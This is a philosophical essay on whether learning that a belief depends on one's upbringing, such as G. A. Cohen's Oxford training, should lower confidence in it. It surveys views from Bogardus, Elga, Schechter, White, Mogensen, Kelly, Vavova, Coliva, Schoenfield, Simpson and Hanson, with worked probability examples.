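Bogardus also argues that knowledge does not require safety. Smith looks at the world's most accurate clock at 8:22 and believes that it is 8:22. The clock is working, but a radioactive isotope left beside it may decay at any moment and freeze the display at 8:22. She could easily have looked a minute later and been wrong. Bogardus thinks it obvious that she knows the time. Some readers will disagree, but even if he is right, she knows it while unaware of the isotope. If a colleague told her about it, she would be foolish not to check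 her phone. So the case counts against treating a lack of safety as a blocking debunker, but it leaves open whether learning that a belief is unsafe can undermine it. This matters because the contingency argument is addressed to people who have learned how their beliefs arose.

He would add that reflective believers have nothing to fear in any case. If Hick's pluralism and Kitcher's atheism are safe because they came from rational reflection, which Bogardus says could not easily go wrong, then so are the beliefs of Christians who have reflected. This is a fair reply to critics who exempt themselves. It does not help with Cohen's puzzle, where reflection itself seems to have gone wrong. The Harvard graduates reflected on the same arguments as Cohen did, and either they or the Oxford graduates got the answer wrong.

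The version Bogardus considers strongest is close to the repaired form of Kitcher's symmetry argument, and he gives reflective believers the same exemption from it. He also says that churchgoers who are blamelessly unaware of all this may remain entirely rational. That seems right, so this version too can be at most an undermining debunker.

### Counting it as luck

Perhaps the trouble is just luck, since Cohen happened to choose one university and meet its teachers. The legal philosopher Dworkin gives the most relaxed answer, in *Objectivity and Truth* (1996). As *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) reports it, someone whose belief rests on good evidence may "count it as a piece of luck" that her upbringing led her to it. Vavova objects that this would let people ignore even evidence that someone had hypnotised them.

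Luck in acquiring evidence does not prevent knowledge. Bogardus imagines an elderly friend of Copernicus in 1515, who learns from him that the earth goes round the sun years before anyone else hears of the data. Had the friend lived elsewhere, he would have trusted other experts and believed the opposite. But given what Copernicus told him, it is no accident that he is right. Bogardus takes this distinction from Peter Unger, who held that knowledge rules out only accidents in the connection between the believer and the fact. Unger's example of an accident that prevents knowledge is a servant who tells his employer, as a prank, that there is a rosebush on the estate. There happens to be one, so the employer's belief is true, but he doesn't know that there is a rosebush.

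Copernicus's friend has evidence that other people lack. Cohen would have met much the same arguments at Harvard but judged them differently, so if he was lucky, he was lucky in how he judged them. Elga (2008) discusses this harder kind of case in *Lucky to be rational*. He supposes that the scholar chose between Harvard and Oxford by tossing a coin, and describes two ways the choice might have mattered.

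In the first, both universities teach the same standards of reasoning, but students everywhere are too easily impressed by the local experts. Elga compares this to hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that can impair a pilot's judgment while she still feels fully confident. If she calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii and then notices that she is flying dangerously high, she should be much less sure of the calculation, even if she did it flawlessly. Likewise, the scholar should be less sure because he has evidence that he broke his own rules.

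In the second case, Harvard and Oxford teach different standards, and their students apply them perfectly. Elga thinks the scholar then has no special reason to doubt himself. One objection is that at least one university's standards must be wrong, so the scholar had at least a 50 per cent chance of ending up with an unjustified view, and he has no independent reason to think he was lucky. Elga answers that this is no worse than the general sceptical worry that any consistent set of beliefs might be unjustified. Both arguments infer "I should not be confident that I got this right" from "I have no independent reason to think I did". Whatever blocks that inference in one case, he says, will block it in the other.

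This argument is too quick. You might reasonably trust your judgment until you have a reason to doubt it, which would answer the general sceptic. You might still reasonably withdraw that trust if you learned that a process had at least a 50 per cent chance of misleading you. Merely knowing that error is possible doesn't establish how likely it is.

Elga also argues from the case of twins called Jack and Jill. Their parents tossed a coin and gave Jill a treatment that makes arguments for God seem stronger, and Jack one that makes them seem weaker. It must be possible for Jill to find this out, for example from video footage. When she does, she will still have some opinion about God and will know that it came partly from the toss. Elga concludes that it must sometimes be reasonable to say "I got lucky" about one's own judgments. He admits that this would be a feeble thing to say if the coin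 had decided whether someone put your brain in a vat and fed it fake experiences. But he thinks that we can always step back from how things look and correct for it, which we cannot always do with our considered judgment.

Jill's opinion still depends on the toss only because Elga stipulates that the treatment also affects her judgment after she learns about it. Without this stipulation, she and Jack could both use their untreated judgment about the video and the drugs and move towards the middle. Most people who learn about the influence of their upbringing have some judgment that it has not affected. Cohen's views about how students defer to teachers, for example, did not come from Oxford's views about meaning.

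Schechter replies that Elga has overlooked a further case. Your standards may have been fine when you formed the belief, and may themselves tell you to be less confident once you discover what influenced it. He thinks our standards are often like this, because we generally prefer theories that explain striking facts to theories that treat them as accidents. It is striking when someone is reliable about a difficult subject. If she finds out that her reliability could only be an accident, she has some reason to doubt that she is reliable at all. (Schechter makes a possible exception for the most basic rules of reasoning, which perhaps nobody can rationally distrust.)

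Schechter compares two beliefs about where your standards came from. In one, a benevolent God gave you the correct standards. In the other, God chose among many consistent sets of standards by tossing coins. You have no independent reason to trust your standards in either case, but the second belief is much more disturbing. Elga cannot easily explain this difference. Schechter explains it by noting that only the first belief gives you an explanation of why your standards would be correct.

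Schechter is more convincing in this exchange, although such explanations are easy to find. He allows that your explanation need only be good by your own standards, so an Oxford philosopher can say that his tutors were unusually good at spotting bad arguments. This has the same problem as Plantinga's appeal to the Holy Spirit, since a Harvard philosopher can say that about his own tutors too.

### How much the counterfactual establishes

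Suppose nine in ten Oxford students of Cohen's year came to accept the distinction, and nine in ten at Harvard came to reject it. If Oxford's figure would be just as likely whether or not the distinction is real, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a stranger who hears that an Oxford graduate accepts the distinction learns nothing about whether it is real, just as the driver learns nothing from the stuck gauge. But perhaps Oxford's philosophers would probably have rejected the distinction if it were a mistake, and only Harvard's would have held the same view either way. "I would have believed otherwise at Harvard" is true in both cases.

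So Cohen cannot infer from the counterfactual how much confidence to give up, or whether to give up any. But if he would have met the same arguments at Harvard, the counterfactual does show that his opinion depended on his training as well as on the arguments. He then has good reason to ask how reliable that training was, a question he might never have asked if everyone he knew had gone to Oxford.

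## Whether the worry is only disagreement with a possible self

Cohen learned that his training had helped to produce his belief in the analytic/synthetic distinction, and that many able philosophers who knew the same arguments rejected the distinction. He learned both things together, so it is hard to tell which should bother him. According to the Disagreement Hypothesis, it is the disagreement, because the contingency of a belief gives you a reason for doubt only by revealing that people as able as you to judge the question disagree with you, or would have.

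Roger White argued for this in 2010, and Mogensen's *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement* (2016) also defends it. Mogensen calls the unease people feel when they find that a belief depends on arbitrary features of their background "contingency anxiety". He claims only that if such cases involve defeaters, they do so because of disagreement. Someone who thinks disagreement doesn't defeat beliefs can therefore accept his hypothesis without worrying that her beliefs depend on where she went to university.

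### Correlation and No Correlation

White compares two cases. In Correlation, Oxford graduates believe p and Harvard graduates deny it. In No Correlation, just as many philosophers believe p and just as many deny it, but their opinions have nothing to do with where they studied. White concludes that an Oxford graduate who believes p has no more reason to doubt it in Correlation than in No Correlation.

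If the philosophers split evenly, half of them are wrong in both cases, whichever answer is true. Even in No Correlation, something explains why each philosopher ended up on her side, perhaps the order in which she read the articles or a remark a friend made at lunch. That influence probably has as little to do with the truth of p as the choice of university does. In Correlation, one such influence is just easier to notice.

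An uneven split is different. Suppose 60 philosophers believe p and 40 deny it, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If they judge independently, each of the 20 extra votes for p has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and together they have a ratio of 1.5²⁰, which is more than 3,000. But if the 60 absorbed Oxford's view and the 40 absorbed Harvard's, there are in effect only two votes, and if the two universities are equally reliable, the ratio is 1. The Oxford graduate then has much less support from her colleagues in Correlation than in No Correlation. A defender of the hypothesis can accept this, because training still matters only by changing how much evidence other people's agreement and disagreement provide.

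White also criticises the third premise of Cohen's Argument, which says that people differ because of their upbringing and not because some have better grounds. Both explanations can be true. A doctor and her brother may disagree about a rash because only she went to medical school, which also gave her better grounds. So Cohen cannot conclude that his grounds are no better than a Harvard graduate's just because he holds his view as a result of studying at Oxford. He needs a further reason, and the obvious one is that people as able as he is have examined the same grounds and rejected them.

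### What peers should do when they disagree

On the conciliatory view, epistemic peers who disagree should each move towards the other's opinion. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that if he had no more reason to suspect an error in the other person's mind than in his own, comparing their judgments would reduce him to "a state of neutrality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives the example of Danny and Janice, who almost always get the same grades in mathematics. When their answers to a homework problem have differed, each has been right 40 per cent of the time, and both have been wrong the other 20 per cent. If Danny learns that Janice has a different answer to the latest problem, and he has no special reason to think he did better on this one, he should give his own answer about a 40 per cent chance of being right.

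On the steadfast view, you may keep your opinion. Kelly, in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, argues that once you have examined the evidence thoroughly, the mere fact that a peer disagrees does not make it irrational to go on believing as you do. One of his examples of a controversial question is whether Truman dropped the atomic bomb partly to intimidate the Soviet Union. Suppose two equally able historians have read the same documents, which support the answer yes, but one of them misreads them. When they meet, their evidence consists of the documents plus two opposed opinions. If the opinions cancel out, the documents still support yes. Kelly points out that chess players of equal skill do not always draw, and the historian who read the documents correctly can likewise think that she did better on this occasion without thinking herself the better historian.

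The historian who misread the documents can say all this too. Kelly accepts that, and holds that the reasonable one is typically whoever judged the evidence correctly. But neither historian can use that fact to find out whether she is the one who did. The altitude gave Elga's pilot reason to doubt even a flawless calculation, and an equally good colleague's opposite answer seems to give a historian the same kind of reason. Vavova notes that Kelly had backed away from his early position by 2010.

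If the Disagreement Hypothesis is correct, how much Cohen should worry also depends on which side of this dispute is right. He should be much less confident if the conciliatory view is right, but on Kelly's early view he should look at Quine's arguments again and keep his belief if they still seem bad.

### When nobody actually disagrees

An obvious difficulty for the hypothesis is that discovering a belief is contingent can be troubling even if nobody rejects it. White considers a version of Cohen's story in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that if it had any, they would reject the distinction. White grants that this undermines Cohen's belief. Vavova reports that White thinks this is because smart, thoughtful students would come out of Harvard rejecting the distinction, in which case "we have really just come back to the issue of disagreement".

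This reply gives weight to opponents who do not exist, and you can imagine one for any belief. Somebody could study all the evidence about the shape of the earth and decide that it is a cube. If such people counted, nobody could be confident of anything. A blog post, *ideal disagreement* (2010), repeats a commenter's comparison with thermometers. If your thermometer actually gives a different reading from mine, I learn something about the temperature, but I learn nothing by imagining that it does. (The blogger thinks that in another kind of dispute, which he calls ideal disagreement, it makes no difference whether the disagreement is actual.) You can imagine a careful person reaching any conclusion, so imagining it doesn't show how often careful people would reach it.

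Counting only actual opponents is no better. *Persistent disagreement*, an essay in the journal Seminar, describes a woman whose peer disagrees with her about the fate of the Neanderthals. On the conciliatory view she should suspend judgment, but she has such a peer only by chance. If he had become a dentist, she would have had nobody to disagree with, and her evidence about the Neanderthals would have been no better. Kelly gives an example in which an intolerant tyrant has killed the many people who would reject a view. The survivors agree, but their agreement obviously does nothing to support what they believe.

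Kelly concludes that actual disagreement need be no more threatening than some kinds of merely possible disagreement, and Cohen agrees, but they draw opposite lessons. Cohen thinks the possible twin is as disturbing as a real one would be. Kelly thinks a possible opponent is disturbing only if there are strong arguments she could use. In that case the arguments are the reason for doubt and the opponent adds nothing, and the same would then be true of real opponents.

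He supports this with Newcomb's Problem. You may take a closed box alone or together with a second box that contains a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if she expected you to take it alone. When Robert Nozick put the problem to people in the 1960s, they divided almost evenly. Kelly imagines a world with exactly our arguments on both sides, in which everyone who studies the problem happens to favour taking only the closed box. He finds it extremely dubious that a student there should reach a different conclusion from a student here, since both have the same arguments. He adds that hardly any philosopher believes that we cannot know whether other people have minds, yet nobody treats the shortage of such sceptics as an objection to scepticism.

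Kelly is right that who happens to exist cannot make an argument stronger or weaker, but it can affect how well anyone can judge the argument's strength. A student who found every expert on one side would normally have good reason to think she had overlooked something in the arguments for the other. She can ignore their agreement in Kelly's example only because he stipulates that it has no deep explanation and that equally able people could easily have divided. She therefore knows something about how competent judges, including possible opponents, tend to respond to the arguments, and she does not get that information by inspecting the arguments herself. Kelly does allow that real opponents have a practical role in reminding people how strong the other case is. Similarly, an unexpected discovery can refute a philosopher's claim that something is impossible, even though he could in principle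 have thought of the counterexample himself. That would explain why meeting a twin is more unsettling than reading about one.

### Which possible selves count

Mogensen would call the opponents whom the tyrant killed "arbitrarily absent". The term applies when nobody holds the opposing view, but for a reason that has nothing to do with the merits of the question. Disagreement over Newcomb's Problem might instead end because someone thinks of an ingenious argument that convinces everyone who used to favour taking one box that they were wrong. The former dissenters are then absent for a good reason, and nobody needs to worry about what they would have said without the argument.

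Bogardus uses a slightly different test in a paper on evolution and morality. *Evolution and Moral Disagreement* (Klenk 2018) explains the test as saying that possible disagreement matters if it could easily have occurred. The ingenious argument counts against this test. Its inventor might have thought of it only by luck, so that the old disagreement could easily have continued, but that is no reason to ignore the argument now that everyone has it.

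So a counterfactual self should count if there is good reason to think that she would have disagreed, would have been about as well informed and as good at judging, and doesn't exist only because of something irrelevant. The Cohen who went to Harvard seems to meet all three conditions. He would have had the same talents and read much the same articles, and the only reason he doesn't exist is that Cohen thought Massachusetts sounded dull. How strongly he counts depends on how likely he was to reject the distinction.

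Someone who believes the earth is round is much less threatened by the possible self who believes it is flat. If she had grown up in a flat-earth cult, she probably wouldn't have seen most of the evidence. Even an opponent who had seen all of it need not count as a full peer. The encyclopedia entry distinguishes thinking that someone is as likely as you are to judge a question correctly from thinking that she is as likely as you are to be right if the two of you turn out to disagree. You may think the first about a friend and climate change, and still say in advance that if she turns out to deny that the planet is warming, there is a 95 per cent chance that you are right and she is wrong. Danny cannot say this about Janice. Whether Cohen can say it about a Harvard graduate depends on whether he may rely on his own assessment of Quine's arguments or needs an independent reason.

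Klenk uses the peerhood requirement to argue against extending the hypothesis to all of morality. Darwin speculated that if humans lived like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Mogensen and Bogardus take our evolutionary past to imply disagreement with beings who might have evolved in our place. Klenk replies that in nearby alternatives to our history, people would not disagree with us about all our moral beliefs, while in remote ones, the beings who disagreed would not be our peers. This is a serious problem for an argument meant to threaten every moral belief at once. Cohen's case avoids this problem because a different choice of university would have been enough to produce an opponent almost exactly like him.

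### Errors that everyone shares

Vavova thinks that the Disagreement Hypothesis confuses correlation with causation. Perhaps every belief with an irrelevant influence has at least one possible opponent, namely the believer as she would have been without that influence. It doesn't follow that the influence is worrying because of this opponent. Vavova agrees with Mogensen that arbitrarily absent disagreement can be evidence of error, but she denies that a belief's origin can count against it only in this way.

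Vavova's counterexamples are errors that everyone shares. An evil dictator might brainwash a whole population, leaving nobody to dissent. Psychologists might discover a bias that distorts everyone's thinking in the same direction. Evolution might have inclined humans towards certain beliefs because they helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they were true. Vavova adds that evolution might have stopped at slugs, in which case nobody could have disagreed with us, but that would hardly be a reason to trust the beliefs evolution gave us.

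A defender could reply that the brainwashing dictator is just like Kelly's tyrant. Both got rid of people who would have disagreed, so the disagreement is arbitrarily absent. This reply works if the dictator taught something that his subjects would otherwise have rejected. But suppose he chose the belief at random, and his subjects find this out but don't know what they would have thought if he had left them alone. They might well have believed the same thing. They have no particular opponent to worry about, but they have lost their reason for the belief. The driver with the stuck fuel gauge is in the same position, since no other gauge disagrees with hers and a working one might also have pointed to full.

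Mogensen's hypothesis is about beliefs that depend on arbitrary features of a person's background, so a defender could say that the gauge and dictator cases are a different subject. The hypothesis might then be true of Cohen and the twins, but we would need another explanation of why the driver should ignore her gauge. Vavova explains all of these cases by saying that the believer has evidence that her belief may not be reliably formed. Disagreement fits this explanation because when two thermometers disagree, at least one must be wrong. She adds that different kinds of evidence often suggest different kinds of error. If two people disagree about a sum, one has probably made a slip, whereas an irrelevant influence usually suggests something more systematic, such as bias.

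Her account covers more cases, but she still has to explain White's pair. When opinion is evenly split, discovering that it follows place of training does not seem to make error any more likely. She can say that the discovery changes only what kind of error to suspect. In Cohen's case, though, the disagreement also shows that there was an error at all. If he had learned only that Oxford influenced him, he would not have known whether the influence was for better or worse. Vavova therefore needs to say how else he could know, and her principle about independent reasons to think oneself mistaken is meant to do this.

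Mogensen recognises that his own hypothesis also faces a difficulty. If the worry is only about disagreement, it may seem irrelevant whether a person knows what influenced her belief. He argues that his hypothesis can explain why this knowledge matters. One way is that knowing about an influence can make it harder to dismiss an opponent. Cohen might once have assumed that philosophers who rejected the distinction had not thought hard enough about it. He could no longer assume this once he saw that philosophers' opinions, including his own, matched the prevailing view at their university.

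Defenders of the hypothesis have a harder time saying which possible opponents count. To call a disagreement arbitrarily absent, we must first judge that whatever removed it had no bearing on the truth. We judge this to be so of the tyrant but not of the ingenious argument. So we have to assess how people came to agree before we can decide whether a missing opponent matters, and that looks very much like asking whether they formed their beliefs reliably.

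### Disagreements without a common method

Most of these examples assume that the two sides share a way of assessing evidence, even if one of them uses it badly. Coliva (2025), in *Deep disagreements and the genealogical challenge*, considers disputes in which they do not share one. The genealogical challenge is her name for the charge "you just believe that because you were brought up to believe it". She applies it to what Wittgenstein called hinges, the propositions that people hold fixed in order to investigate others. Fossils, for instance, are evidence about the distant past only for someone who already takes for granted that the earth was not created a few minutes ago with the fossils in it.

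Coliva thinks people typically acquire hinges from their upbringing without ever checking them, and that this does not always make the hinges irrational. Wittgenstein, for example, was convinced that nobody had ever been far from the earth. People now take something different for granted only because they live later, and Coliva thinks such hinges can be rational at the time. She also defends hinges that are part of what it is to be rational, since nobody could give reasons for anything without them. But she thinks it is not rational to keep a hinge when you know that your reasons for it beg the question or are no stronger than the reasons for an incompatible one. She calls a dispute "deep" when the two sides hold incompatible hinges that prevent them from settling it by a common method. Whether a religious or moral dispute is deep depends on the hinge.

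This is close to Cohen's Principle. Coliva allows that a thesis such as the analytic/synthetic distinction could become a hinge for a school of philosophy, and it had nearly become one in the Oxford that Cohen describes. A student trained there would have trouble assessing Quine's case against the distinction without relying on the distinction itself. He would also find it hard to say whether a Harvard graduate was his peer, because the two might disagree about what counts as good philosophical judgment.

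Coliva's account gives the Disagreement Hypothesis some support. If people typically get all their hinges from their upbringing, then upbringing cannot explain why some hinges are rational and others are not. Part of the difference is whether the believer knows of an incompatible hinge supported by equally good reasons. She can know of such a hinge even if nobody holds it, so a believer who worked out the case for it alone would be in the same position as one who met her twin.

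## When the origin of a belief is evidence of error

According to Vavova, Cohen should be troubled to learn that Oxford influenced him only if this gives him reason to think that he is mistaken. She therefore asks which influences are irrelevant to a belief's truth and, separately, which of those are a problem. Being born in San Francisco may have shaped Elise's views on gay rights and has no bearing on whether they are true, but it doesn't follow that they are wrong.

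### The priming experiment

In Vavova's main example, you take part in an experiment in which you watch a video and then read data about pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients, a subject you know nothing about. The data seem to support the therapy so overwhelmingly that you buy your grandmother a puppy, even though she hates animals. The experimenters then email you to explain that half the participants saw a video with subliminal cues that primed them to read the data in a particular way, and that all of them reached the conclusion the cues favoured. The other half saw a video without cues, and the experimenters cannot say which group you were in.

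You may have been in the unprimed group and read the data correctly. But it would be absurd to conclude that you escaped the priming because pet therapy works and you believe it does. The experimenter can reasonably say "How lucky that I wasn't primed!" She knows that somebody might have primed her, much as she knows that she might be adopted, but she has no evidence that anybody did. You have evidence that there is about a one-half chance you were primed.

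Vavova makes the same contrast with two conversations over coffee. In one, a friend remarks that you might both be brains in vats. In the other, she confesses that she tossed a coin yesterday to decide whether to put your brain in a vat and simulate today's meeting, or just take you out for coffee. In the first conversation, she has only mentioned a possibility that was always there. Her confession is much worse news, whatever you think about scepticism in general, because it means the probability is 50 per cent.

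Vavova draws the Good Independent Reason Principle from these cases: if you have a good independent reason to think you are mistaken about p, you must adjust your confidence in p accordingly, as far as you can. She uses "mistaken" broadly, to cover being irrational, overconfident or unreliable as well as believing something false. The principle applies the same way whether the reason comes from a disagreement, a hypnotist or an upbringing.

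### How far confidence should fall

Vavova offers no general formula for the adjustment, because it depends on how likely the influence was and how much harm it does. Some invented figures show how the two combine. Suppose that unprimed participants are right 90 per cent of the time and primed participants 50 per cent of the time. A participant with an even chance of having been in either group should expect to be right

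(0.5 × 90%) + (0.5 × 50%) = 70% of the time.

If she was 90 per cent confident before the email, she should now be 70 per cent confident. The figure falls by four points for every ten-point rise in the chance that she was in the primed group:

| Chance that she was in the primed group | Chance that she is right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 10% | 86% |
| 30% | 78% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 62% |
| 100% | 50% |

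How much priming reduces accuracy matters as much as how likely a participant is to have been primed. If primed participants were still right 80 per cent of the time, an even chance of having been primed would lower her confidence only to 85 per cent. If they were right just 20 per cent of the time, a participant who knew she had been primed should believe the opposite of what she had concluded.

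She can do better than 70 per cent if she learns which way the cues pointed. Suppose that pet therapy was as likely to work as not, that the cues made everyone who saw them conclude that it works, and that unprimed participants are right 90 per cent of the time whichever answer is true. Then half of all participants were primed and concluded that it works, and another quarter reached the same conclusion unprimed. So two in three of those who reached this conclusion were primed, and anyone who reached it should be only about 63 per cent confident. Anyone who concluded that it doesn't work can be sure that she wasn't primed, and can go back to 90 per cent. In the same way, a student who comes to agree with her teachers has more reason to suspect their influence than one who comes to disagree with them.

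### When Cohen should worry

Vavova tries the principle on several versions of Cohen's story. In the first, Oxford and Harvard are each hiring a cook, and a coin toss decides which of two candidates goes where. One of them sprinkles antidepressants on academics' food to cheer them up. The side effects include sleepiness, anxiety and false beliefs that no facts can change. Cohen knows all this but doesn't know which cook Oxford got. He can't tell from how he feels, since philosophers are often tired and anxious anyway. He is in much the same position as the participant in the experiment, or a worse one, because he doesn't know which of his beliefs the drug would have affected and may be unable to correct them. This is so whether or not anybody disagrees with him.

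In the version closest to real life, Cohen thinks the two universities are equally good at training philosophers, and his years at Oxford have not changed his mind. Yet their graduates reach opposite conclusions about the analytic/synthetic distinction. If there is a fact of the matter, one university has been leading its students to the wrong conclusion, and Cohen has no independent reason to think it was Harvard.

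Suppose again that nine in ten graduates of each university take the local view. Whichever side is right, nine in ten graduates of one university are right, but only one in ten of the other's. If Cohen thinks he is equally likely to have attended either the better or the worse university, he should expect to be right (0.5 × 90%) + (0.5 × 10%) = 50% of the time. He loses more confidence than the participant because graduates of the worse university are right only one time in ten, while people who were primed were still right at least half the time. Vavova can therefore explain how Cohen could learn that something had gone wrong, but in this version he learns it partly from the disagreement. The two cooks better illustrate her claim that a belief's origin can be worrying without disagreement.

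Cohen might answer that the distinction is real, so Harvard must have been the worse place to study it. This repeats the mistake in the participant's reply about pet therapy. It relies on the disputed belief, so it is not an independent reason. The flaws he found in Quine's arguments are not an independent reason either.

### When he need not

In another version, Quine was enormously charismatic and Ayer was a bore. Cohen could then suspect that Harvard students were more likely to have been swayed by their teacher's charisma. Or perhaps charisma has more influence in small, concentrated departments, and Oxford philosophy was more spread out. Vavova does not claim that any of this is true, only that Cohen could reasonably count himself lucky if he had evidence of it.

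Cohen could do so even if he had learned about charismatic teachers in a psychology class that only Oxford offered, because that evidence would have nothing to do with meaning or with Quine's arguments. The requirement is therefore much easier to meet than it would be if he had to set aside everything he learned at Oxford.

Vavova says that in this version he doesn't need to revise his belief. That seems a little generous unless the evidence about the teachers is very good. If that evidence made him 80% sure that Harvard was the place that misled its students, he should expect to be right (0.8 × 90%) + (0.2 × 10%) = 74% of the time. That is well above 50%, but it leaves plenty of room for doubt.

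The principle also helps Cohen's round-earth believer, because it requires her to revise her belief only if she has an independent reason to think she is mistaken. She does not first need an independent reason to trust her upbringing, and she has no reason to think that a flat-earth cult would have taught her astronomy as well as her school did.

### Having too little left to judge with

A stricter rule, which Vavova calls the No Independent Reason Principle, reverses the burden of proof. It requires you to lower your confidence unless you have a good independent reason to think you are not mistaken. Roger White suspected that something like this rule lay behind Cohen's worry, and he objected that it leads to general scepticism. Nobody has an independent reason to think that she is not a brain in a vat, since a good enough simulation would supply the same evidence. Vavova agrees and rejects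 the rule. Her own principle does not require you to lower your confidence merely because you could be wrong.

Her last version of Cohen's story shows how much the two rules differ. In it, all of Cohen's other beliefs rest on his belief in the analytic/synthetic distinction. To assess his reliability independently, he would have to set aside that belief and everything that rests on it, which would leave him with nothing to judge with. The stricter rule would require him to give up his belief in the distinction because he cannot make this assessment, but on Vavova's principle he may keep it. She defends this by pointing out that we can assess evidence only by taking some other things for granted.

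This has the awkward consequence that the more thoroughly a belief has spread through someone's thinking, the less reason she has to doubt it. If a sect trains a child thoroughly enough in its doctrine, whom to trust and what counts as evidence, she will have no independent reason to think she is mistaken, while a half-hearted member who still trusts outsiders may have several. Vavova could reply that hardly anyone is in this position, since even the child in the sect trusts her eyes and may have noticed that her elders are often wrong about things she can check, such as the weather.

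That is a fair reply about complete pyramids, but partial ones are common. Cohen's opinion of which philosophers have good judgment probably depends partly on what Oxford taught him about good philosophy. If he sets aside too little, his assessment will favour Oxford, and if he sets aside too much, he can't make one. Vavova admits that philosophers still have to work out what counts as independent and how to set aside what doesn't.

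### If more than one answer is rational

A permissivist may see no need for any of this. If Cohen's evidence made either answer rational, his belief would have been rational whichever university he attended. Schoenfield (2014) defends a version of this reply in *Permission to Believe*. She thinks that what it is rational for people to believe depends partly on their epistemic standards, meaning their ways of getting from evidence to opinions, which they expect to lead them to the truth. On this view, palaeontologists can disagree about what killed the dinosaurs without any of them being irrational. She also doubts that there is an exact number of black ravens, such as 28, that anyone must see before it is rational to conclude that all ravens are black.

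Schoenfield begins with a student who has solved a logic problem and then learns that her teacher tossed a coin to decide whether to slip her a drug. People who take the drug nearly always get such problems wrong. Leaving aside her reasoning about the problem, there is a good chance that her belief is irrational and a good chance that it is false. She should clearly be less sure of her answer, and either of these could explain why.

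The difference matters for a woman who believes in God because she grew up in a religious community, and who would have become an atheist elsewhere on the same evidence. Schoenfield assumes that both responses are rational. The woman then has no reason to fear that her belief is irrational, so she must doubt it only if the chance of falsehood is enough by itself. Schoenfield argues that it is not enough:

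1. Imagine a perfectly rational man who sits alone in a cave, weighs the arguments and concludes that God exists. No community has influenced him.
2. He knows that someone else could rationally reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.
3. If he sets aside his own reasoning, he has no grounds for expecting that, of the two rational answers, he would pick the true one.
4. So if a good chance of falsehood were enough, he would have to give up his belief too, and so would everyone else in a permissive case.
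5. There would then be no permissive cases, which contradicts permissivism.

This shows that a permissivist cannot accept the second explanation, but someone who finds that explanation plausible can treat it as a reason to reject permissivism. If the man in the cave knows that equally rational people divide evenly on the question, perhaps he should be unsure whether or not anyone influenced him. Two incompatible answers may both be rational, but at most one of them is true, and Cohen wanted to know whether his was. Schoenfield also accepts a slightly odd combination of attitudes. She thinks a woman should refuse a pill that would replace her standards with other rational ones, since the woman expects her own to do better, but need not worry if she discovers that she took the pill years ago.

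Simpson (2017) argues in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection* that this only moves the problem. If your standards are less likely than mine to lead to the truth, it is odd for me to call them fully rational, and if they are just as good, it is odd for me to prefer mine. He illustrates the discomfort with a woman offered a bet that would double her stake if p is true. She is 60 per cent confident of p, but thinks it would be just as rational to be 20 per cent confident. At 60 per cent, she should expect to gain an average of 20 cents per dollar staked, but at 20 per cent, she should expect to lose an average of 60 cents.

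Simpson answers that different standards can suit people with different abilities. In his example, the fictional detective Veronica Mars is very good at spotting insincere witnesses, so she judges each statement separately. Nancy Drew lacks that skill but is excellent at seeing how a large body of evidence fits together. From the same evidence, Mars thinks it 70 per cent likely that X is guilty, and Drew thinks it 70 per cent likely that Y is. Each has a good record with her own method and would do badly with the other's, so each can keep her method without thinking the other irrational.

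This defence is of little use to Cohen. He would have had the same natural abilities at Harvard, so he can't easily say that Oxford's standards suit him and Harvard's would not have. Simpson also concedes that if Mars learned that Drew's record was as good as her own, she might have to move towards Drew's opinion, and Cohen already thinks that Harvard graduates are as good as he is.

Vavova replies that even if permissivism is true, people can violate their own standards. Someone who values consistency may still form inconsistent beliefs through bias, wishful thinking or a poor memory, and learning about an irrelevant influence can be evidence that this has happened. Only an extreme permissivist, who thinks that any response to the evidence is rational, can rule out this kind of error.

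Schoenfield thinks Cohen may have this problem. He already had standards of reasoning when he arrived at Oxford, and the belief he acquired there may conflict with them. She is less worried about religious beliefs from early childhood, because the believer's other opinions probably formed around them and are likely to fit. So on her view, an earlier and deeper influence gives less cause for concern. Many people would expect the opposite, and this conclusion is uncomfortably similar to the upside-down pyramid.

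### Where starting opinions come from

Differences in standards are often differences in priors. A prior is the set of probabilities someone starts with before considering any evidence. Two people who reason perfectly from the same evidence can still disagree if their priors differ. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues that they usually can't justify their disagreement just by citing their different priors if they also accept ordinary scientific accounts of where starting opinions come from.

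Imagine yourself before you had a prior, not yet knowing which one you would get. You have views about how genes and upbringing give people their priors, and about how likely various claims are to be true in each case. Hanson calls these probabilities your pre-prior. Nobody was ever really in this position, but he uses it to describe what you now think about how your opinions arose. For two people, his argument runs as follows:

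1. Let P be your actual prior and P′ the other person's, and let E be the claim you disagree about.
2. Your prior should be what you would get by updating your pre-prior on the news that you received P and the other person received P′. So your pre-prior probability for E, given that news, should be P(E). Hanson calls this requirement pre-rationality.
3. The requirement also covers the case in which the two of you received each other's priors. Your pre-prior probability for E, given that news, should be P′(E).
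4. Suppose you think that such a swap would have nothing to do with whether E is true. Then your pre-prior probability for E is the same in both cases.
5. So P(E) and P′(E) are equal, and you and the other person should have started with the same opinion about E.

Hanson's example is a pair of astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Suppose one starts with a prior probability of 80 per cent and the other with 30. By step 3, the first astronomer has to think that if their priors had been swapped, the universe would have been only 30 per cent likely to be infinite. But nothing about how people inherit genes or copy their elders connects an astronomer's temperament with the size of the universe. Likewise, a brother who inherited his mother's gene for optimism has no reason to think that it leads to more accurate beliefs than the gene for pessimism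 his sister inherited from their father.

The argument requires only that each person's opinions be consistent with her views about where those opinions came from, so people need not share a pre-prior. If Cohen treats the habits of judgment he learned at Oxford as part of his prior, he can apply the same test. If he and a Harvard student had swapped places, the analytic/synthetic distinction would have been just as real, so he can't treat his starting point as special.

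Hanson concludes that you have no basis for thinking your beliefs are more accurate than other people's unless you have some basis for thinking your prior came from a process that tracks the truth better than theirs did. This is closer to the stricter rule that Vavova rejects, because it requires a positive reason to trust yourself. But Hanson requires that reason only when you compare yourself with other people, so you don't have to prove that you are not a brain in a vat.

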